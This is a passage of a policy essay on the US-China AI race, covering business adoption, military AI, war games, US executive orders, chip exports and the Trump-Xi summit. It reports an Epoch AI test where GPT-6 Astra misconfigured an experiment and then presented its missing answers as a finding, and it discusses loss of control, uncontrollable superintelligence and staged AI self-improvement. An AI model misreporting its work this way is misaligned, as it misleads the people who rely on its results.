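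This counts strongly against the sceptics and makes the panel's dates look late. But 18 months of benchmark scores and revenue are a limited test. Someone could predict both correctly and still be wrong about how soon AI will run a research programme by itself, or what it will do afterwards. And even if the American government knew when automated research would arrive, it would still need to estimate how far China would trail at that point.

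## How quickly AI has changed economies and armed forces

How much stronger a better AI model makes a country depends on what its companies and armed forces do with it, so even an exact measure of the gap between American and Chinese models would not show the difference in power. Businesses are adopting AI quickly, but the effect on national economies has been small so far. In war, AI has changed how soldiers find and hit targets, but it has not yet determined which side wins.

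### Businesses and productivity

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 percent of American businesses now use AI, according to the Census Bureau, and that 28.2 percent expect to be using it within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gave a range of 17 to 20 percent for December 2025 to May 2026, so the share has since risen by at least five percentage points. The current share is 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted half a year ago.

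Older figures are lower partly because the survey question was narrower. It covered the use of AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and has covered its use in any business function since then (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements counts now but might not have counted before.

The survey also gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Neither figure measures how much the firms used it.

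Many more organizations use AI than report higher profits from it. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June, most of them executives and senior managers. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI somewhere, and 80 percent of those who used it at work said it made them more productive. But only 37 percent said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of profits and called its effect significant.

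These are opinions, and a manager may not know how AI affected profits. Still, the profit figure stayed flat while the share of large companies using AI agents widely rose from 27 to 40 percent. An employee who finishes a report by lunchtime adds nothing to profit if the report then waits a week for approval. Competition could also lead companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which would benefit the economy without raising profits.

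A large gain of that kind would eventually appear in productivity, or output per hour worked. In American businesses outside farming, productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the faster period includes three years before ChatGPT existed, and growth in the latest year was no higher than that period's average. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone, but single quarters are too erratic to show a trend.

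AI could be raising productivity without showing up in these figures. If it made firms with a third of the country's workers 3 percent more productive, national productivity would rise by about 1 percent in total, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. A much larger gain would be hard to reconcile with the figures.

Employment data look similar. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a small number, since American employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people every month. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Of the firms that used AI, 11 percent had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of those that didn't. But a few occupations have changed a great deal. Employment in American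 call centres, for example, is 39 percent below its earlier trend.

The largest measurable effect so far comes from building data centres. Goldman estimates that annual American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP, and that construction work linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the usual trend would predict. This investment matters for the rivalry with China even if the average office gains nothing from AI, because the country that owns the chips can run more copies of future AI systems.

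IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect AI to eventually raise productivity in rich countries by 15 percent, with a transition of about ten years. If the United States got the full gain and China got none, the American economy would end up 15 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. That would pay for many ships, but it would not bring the American economy close to ten times the size of China's. The forecast is about employers automating particular tasks, not superintelligence.

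Chinese figures are hard to compare with these because the best-known ones count people instead of businesses. The China Internet Network Information Center reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37 percent of the population. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027, and officials have good reasons to report that they met it. Neither number shows whether Chinese firms earn more from AI than American ones.

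China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most factory robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI. But if AI could run factories well, China would have far more machinery for it to use. The United States might then not lead in production even if it led in AI models.

### Where AI works quickly and where it fails

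AI can greatly speed up large programming projects. Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how one engineer, supervising Claude, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, a job that the lead engineer thought would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

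These projects came with much clearer instructions than most work does, because the old program already showed what the new one should do. Engineers could run both and compare the results. Nobody had to persuade customers, retrain a sales force or get a licence.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested models on its own less clearly defined work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

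Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) nevertheless say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a pilot experiment, set the output limit so low for the models it was testing that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. An employee who did this would be worse than one who failed to finish, because someone might have believed the result.

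Newer models were tested in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) again found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor.

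The 17-point gap is another reason not to infer a balance of power from similar benchmark scores. But Epoch is a single small organization, and people graded the work by hand, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general finding.

AI agents score lower on a wider test, the Remote Labor Index, but their scores have risen faster. The index measures how often an AI's work on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index began. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, about twice the score of the next model, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such projects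 arrive well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job consists of working out what the client wants.

A high score on OpenAI's GDPval, another test built from realistic job tasks, can be misleading. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Epoch's own results suggest that the models still couldn't do the jobs, which is a simpler explanation than companies being slow to adopt them.

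### Armed forces

The war in Ukraine has given armies their best evidence about AI in a large war. Both sides jam the radio link between a small drone and its pilot, and a drone that loses its link usually misses. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) argues that the logical answer is to let the drone recognize and attack its target on its own. Ukraine has been using a limited version of this, in which a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that automatic guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukraine might then need only one or two drones to hit a tank, where it used to need eight or nine.

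That is a large gain from only a cheap chip and a camera, but it did not break the stalemate. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and Ukraine recovered little. Each side copied what worked for the other, and one of the best answers to jamming used no AI. Pilots began controlling drones through many kilometres of thin fibre-optic cable, which no radio signal can block.

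People were flying most of the drones in Ukraine in the spring of 2025, so the casualties drones caused shouldn't simply be credited to AI. It was also disputed how deadly drones were. The Ukrainian legislator Roman Kostenko told the *New York Times* that they were causing about 70 percent of casualties, while RAND still considered artillery far deadlier.

Israel used AI in Gaza mainly to choose targets. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system named Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He wrote that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target. If Abraham's sources were right, AI ended a shortage of targets, and checking them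 became the slow step, which officers then shortened. Israel also had far more firepower than Hamas, yet Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began two years into the war.

The American military has also used AI to save a great deal of labour. Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that combines satellite images and other data to find targets. They reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the Pentagon had started Maven in 2017, and the corps spent years on exercises in which soldiers and programmers sat together and fixed what didn't work. A rival whose AI models were six months behind would have had plenty of time to develop equally good ones, though it might still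 have lacked the corps's experience in using them.

Buying hardware took longer than planned. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years, mainly to counter China. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds.

China's military leaders have planned for what they call "intelligentized" warfare since at least the defence white paper of 2019. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The experts worried that their forces lacked good data, secure networks and reliable ways to test AI, and that commanders might not trust it. Those articles predate the latest models, and China may have made progress that it hasn't published. Its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have had far less chance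 than Ukraine's to find out which systems fail.

An army that trusts a capable but confusing AI system can end up worse off than an army without one. RAND describes how the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew misread a sophisticated combat system that had a poorly designed display.

Cyber operations require less new equipment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in 2025 that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and efficient over the following two years, and would widen the gap between organizations that keep their defences current and those that don't.

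### What slow adoption shows

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most of this. Many of the human and organizational limits they describe are visible in examples such as unchanged profits and Maven's years of exercises, and superintelligence might face the same limits.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that today's AI is slow to take effect because it still needs people to work with it. When a tool does two thirds of a job, a company has to reorganize around it because someone must find and fix the rest. If a system could do the whole job, the company could hire it much as it hires a person, and the system could learn the company's habits by reading its files. If the system could also manage other AIs, it might be able to do the work without the company.

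Epoch's results partly support this reply. If AI still fails at almost every open-ended task that a careful employer gives it, we should expect low productivity growth however flexible companies are. The data can't show how slowly organizations would adopt AI that met their standards, because on most tasks no such AI exists. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges the latest Claude "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but adds that most jobs involve much more than that.

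Adoption might speed up abruptly as AI becomes more reliable. If a report takes ten steps and one bad step ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time produces a usable report about 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and checking its work starts to take more effort than it saves. Hong and colleagues have seen one such case. Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that Epoch dropped the task from its test and now partly automates it in daily work.

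One chart-making task is very weak evidence for a general rule. A real test would track many tasks that AI can clearly do to a professional standard and measure how long employers take to hand them over to AI. If hospitals and ministries still took ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have a much stronger case than any current adoption figure gives them. We could infer little about superintelligence from today's slow average adoption if most employers took only a few months.

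Averages across the economy may be the wrong evidence, since AI use in businesses such as American bakeries makes little difference to China. The AI Futures Project argued that AI companies, the government and the armed forces matter most, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI companies adopt AI quickly. Armies are usually slower, but Ukraine's army put new software into drones within weeks because it was losing soldiers to jamming. Peacetime procurement is a poor guide to how an army would behave if it thought a rival was about to get superintelligence.

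Some of the delays would remain even if AI needed no human help. A programme like Replicator would still need factories, and the enemy would keep adapting, perhaps with something as simple as a reel of cable. A superintelligence might shorten the delays, but the evidence so far does not show by how much.

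## How governments act when they expect superintelligence

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is or what it would really bring, because leaders decide whether to go to war. If Chinese leaders thought an American AI was about to find all their submarines, they might attack even if it could never find any of them.

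Mueller argues that the AI race would cause a war only if some leader had a motive to use force and deterrence failed, meaning that the leader decided force was worth the risk. He thinks war would most likely start with a preventive attack by a state that wants to stop a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. The attacker could hack a data centre, sabotage its power supply or kill researchers, without firing any missiles. A state that already had AGI might also attack others to keep its lead.

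Fearon lists four powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner: weapons nobody can stop, defences nobody can penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A rival might be frightened if it believed in even one of them. Fearon's argument against the first two would reassure only leaders who accepted it.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has. She concludes that a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument holds only if the race is open as well as fast, and a government that thinks it is racing for dominance has good reason to hide its best systems. A fast, secret race would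 combine the uncertainty Kreps describes with the neglect Brundage describes.

A government that fears a rival's AI will not necessarily attack. Mueller points out that China's leaders might be happy to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company.

### Playing through the approach of AGI

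No government has yet faced a rival with AGI, so researchers have used role-playing games to study how one might act. In Intelligence Rising, a workshop for present and future decision-makers, teams play governments and AI companies while AI improves each turn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held over four years. Races between the teams were destabilizing. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was repeatedly critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

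These findings come from the facilitators' experience, with no comparison group. The designers also chose the rules that make careless development dangerous, so the games can't show that racing would be dangerous in reality. The games are better evidence of how people behave once they believe racing is dangerous, and even players who knew about the danger found it hard to stop competing.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players act as senior officials advising the American president. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, AI-driven cyberattacks hit the United States, and it is unclear who or what is behind them. The players couldn't choose a sensible response without knowing, because threatening retaliation might work against a hostile government but would be useless against an AI that nobody controlled. In that case, China might be a helpful partner. RAND concluded that the government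 needs faster ways to identify the source of such an attack, and lines of communication set up in advance.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises of its own while writing *AI 2027*. These exercises helped shape the scenario, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

All these games are limited because no real cities are at risk and a few hours of play leave out most of the bureaucracy that slows real governments down. A Westerner playing the Chinese government is also limited to doing what Westerners expect China to do, which is a serious problem if the main danger is that each side misjudges the other.

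### What the United States has changed

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI companies and the highest priority for AI in defence purchasing, but it had no power to spend money or sign contracts itself.

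A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order calling it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The mission is to train AI models on the government's scientific data and build agents that test hypotheses and automate research. This could speed up a great deal of science, but unlike the commission's proposal, it isn't a programme to reach AGI before China does.

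Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials more specific duties. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. A government that expected one of these models to decide the balance of power would probably want more than voluntary access.

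In September, Trump signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that mainly changed a name. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law allows. A week earlier, on September 22, he had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

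Donald Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" defines the term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as programs that suggest films. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. It provides no new money and no new powers over AI companies.

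The new name makes American statements harder to interpret. Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He might have been stating the dominance view, or he might equally have meant that the country with the best AI will do well, which hardly anyone disputes. The change also had a domestic purpose, because AI had become unpopular. Hindustan Times cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

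On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a committee led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump's post, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), gives the group the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the post didn't specify what authority the group would have. The safety accord that six companies had signed at the White House a few days earlier was voluntary.

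The force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and recommend government action, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is around the start of February 2027. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The group could therefore become important, but so far its main effect has been to change who attends the meetings.

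The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force in October. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it coordinates investigations, advises on legislation and recommends which cases to prioritize, including misuse of AI by foreign states. Prosecutors could already bring such cases before the task force existed.

Another step matters more for rivalry with China. In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon aims to have it operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo. The command is a real change in military organization, but it would make sense even if AI never got much better than it is now.

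The Commerce Department also announced on November 16 that it would require licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that the aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres abroad. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi.

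### What chip sales suggest about American beliefs

Chip policy is a better guide to what the government believes than the words it uses, because restricting sales costs American companies money. On the dominance view, selling a rival the chips that could run an intelligence explosion would be reckless. Yet in December 2025 Trump said he would approve sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". A Brookings commentary replied that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence being close, and that progress seemed to have levelled off. METR and others have since measured an acceleration, which makes the claim about progress look wrong. But the commentary is right that timing matters, because selling somewhat older chips may be good business if superintelligence is decades away.

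Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none, but he pointed out that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That week he suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. A government might treat fighter jets in roughly this way, but it would be an odd plan for someone who expected the race to superintelligence to be over by then.

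Trump's officials also disagree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a harder line. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The rule also followed a scandal over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. The rule is therefore weak evidence that the administration as a whole had come to fear Chinese superintelligence.

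### Chinese policy and the Qiushi article

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should focus on applications, and the "AI Plus" plan sets targets for how widely people and organizations adopt it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this emphasis to government policy and the constraints on Chinese industry. A developer without enough chips to train a bigger model can still sell a cheap one to thousands of factories.

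On November 16, 2026, the day the Commerce Department announced its chip rule, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". According to the summary in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned that in such an event AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

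The article shows at least that people can now discuss the loss-of-control view in official Chinese publications. A Party journal is unlikely to have published a warning of human extinction by accident. But the article could represent the journal's view without signalling a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which might not involve AI improving itself faster and faster.

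Leaders who took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously might become more competitive and try to start one first if they feared the United States more than the AI. If they feared the AI more, they might become more cautious.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that had proposed the Manhattan Project-like programme, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". The evidence that Chinese companies are trying to build self-improving AI has since become much stronger. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic.

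In September researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published the paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the paper's route to self-improvement. At first an AI only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses how to upgrade itself and what it needs to learn, and in the final stage it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers expect self-improvement to be easier to achieve in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery. They call for strict safeguards and give no dates.

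Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie calls AI self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warns that it would make human oversight harder. Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

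Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that China is racing to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A company might want AI to do its engineers' work because engineers are expensive, without expecting superintelligence to follow. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

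Chinese developers also describe obstacles that would make a race hard to win. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent complained that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. He said they can usually reproduce a result within months once someone else has shown it is possible, but few will spend years on an idea that might fail. His description fits a strategy of quickly following the leader much better than an attempt to take the lead. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) has a translation.

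Much of the dispute comes from treating "China" as one actor. Several Chinese companies are clearly competing to automate AI research. There is much less public evidence that the Chinese government has decided to reach superintelligence before the United States. If it had, we might expect it to assign scarce chips to one project and stop its best developers from publishing their models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was still letting anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. A secret programme could still exist, since its managers would try to avoid leaving public evidence.

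American policy could also prompt China to start the race that Helberg described, if officials in Beijing conclude from phrases such as "whoever wins SI wins" that the United States is trying to dominate them. American officials may draw a similar conclusion about China, since one who reads about a "fully self-training system" may not ask whether the Chinese government was involved.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

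Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the September meeting in Washington, the White House announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

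Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the trouble with superintelligence is that "it may be too super", but he gave no details. Days earlier, at the summit, he had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

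The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or guardrails, and it presents the remark as Xi's advice rather than as an agreement between the two men. VOA found that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

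The leaders met Vladimir Putin the same day, and the three reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). So the summit did produce a written text, but not one on military AI.

Bessent also gave two inconsistent descriptions of the agreement. In one, humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes, which would seem to rule out a drone that chooses its own target after losing contact with its pilot. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow the drone as long as a general had ordered the offensive. The second description doesn't define "major", and neither specifies how much a person has to do to be "involved". An officer who approves an AI's target after 20 seconds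 is involved but may not be exercising much judgment.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He added that the Chinese military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep people out of those decisions.

An earlier agreement was narrower but firmer. When President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments published statements affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement also had no means of verification, but each government could cite the other's statement. If China fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the United States could cite only a television interview with its own treasury secretary as evidence of the later agreement.

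Even by Bessent's account, the two countries agreed to nothing that would slow AI development. He told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he considered American labs' lead the best defence against Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The agreement would do little to reassure someone who feared losing control of superintelligence, because a rule about who may launch an attack doesn't stop a company in either country from building an AI that it can't switch off.

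## What each view implies for the United States and China

Whether the United States should sell China its chips, give away its AI models or sign a treaty depends on how AI will develop, which nobody knows. Sullivan and Feldman therefore work out what the United States should do in each of eight possible worlds.

| AI | Copying | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
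| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use an unrivalled lead in a way other countries trust |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks of every kind |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep up research and get AI into wide use early |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
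| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread AI at home and abroad faster than China does |
| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

### Two worlds compared

If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might need a second Manhattan Project. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing labs, which might succeed sooner. It would restrict every layer of the chip supply chain as tightly as it could enforce. It might also seek a joint limit on development with China, though they expect any such deal to be fragile. If the United States won the race, it would have to decide whether to stop everyone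 else from getting superintelligence.

If AI levels off and rivals can copy it easily, much of this effort would be wasted. Secrets would leak anyway, so the government might do better to give away safe versions of American models, in the hope that other countries would build on them instead of Chinese ones. Chip restrictions would achieve less and might hurt American companies' sales abroad. The Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests in poorer countries, would help pay for data centres and networks there. Investors would be reluctant to fund research that competitors could copy, but the United States would still need to keep up with China to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

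Some policies make sense in both worlds. A power station is useful whether it powers a superintelligence or ordinary chatbots. Sullivan and Feldman also recommend investing in computing power, robotics, manufacturing, basic research and alliances in nearly every world. That is sensible, but it resolves few disputes, since hardly anyone in Washington objects to investing in research or robotics. For the more disputed decisions, such as whether to sell chips or publish models, the right choice mostly depends on which world we are in.

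The two worlds in which superintelligence is possible and easy to copy count against the view that close rivals would make it unimportant. No country would dominate for long, but terrorists and rogue states could copy the technology too. Even a short period in which only China had it would leave the United States vulnerable. If China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States should "race defensively", matching each advance with better protection. They also think a shared fear of AI spreading could make an agreement with China more realistic.

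The matrix leaves out whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding this question if superintelligence comes within reach. Someone who holds the loss-of-control view would want to include it from the start, because the answer could reverse the advice to build superintelligence first. The matrix also treats China's strategy as a fact to discover, though Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that it depends partly on what the United States does.

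### Racing first and bargaining later

On the dominance view, the United States should guard its labs, build a lead and then negotiate with China from strength. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would also make AI safer, because a country well ahead could pause to work on alignment, while both sides in a close race would abandon caution.

If a country uses part of its lead for safety work, it has less left to bargain with. A United States that is six months ahead and uses four of them for safety work has a two-month lead left. It would also need to know how far ahead it was, which could be hard to tell because Chinese developers may hide their best models, just as American ones do.

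Rendall and colleagues find other gaps in the plan. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government while keeping its own losses bearable. The plan also depends on an American government that cares about alignment, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

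Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain is hard to believe. The United States would promise not to interfere in China, but nothing would force it to keep its word once it could disarm China. Chinese leaders would foresee this, which gives them a reason to spy, sabotage or bargain early instead of waiting for the offer. The offer would be more credible if the United States made it while China could still refuse.

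Washington would also have to control its own companies. Segal reports that the government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He thinks a lab with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or invent weapons to seize power. The Pentagon has already had a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which it labelled the company a supply chain risk, even as Anthropic's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. Segal writes that in China, the Communist Party is clearly in command.

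### Keeping chips from China

The United States already uses one part of this strategy, export controls. According to Segal, it had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

To argue for protecting that advantage, Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, America has tightened its controls and disrupted Chinese distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, America has done nothing and Chinese companies have caught up. Anthropic also expects that an American lead would make safety talks with China more likely to succeed. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from this policy.

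Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would add stricter controls on the machines that make chips. They write in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) that these controls limit China's chip production for years, while controls on chips limit what it can buy today.

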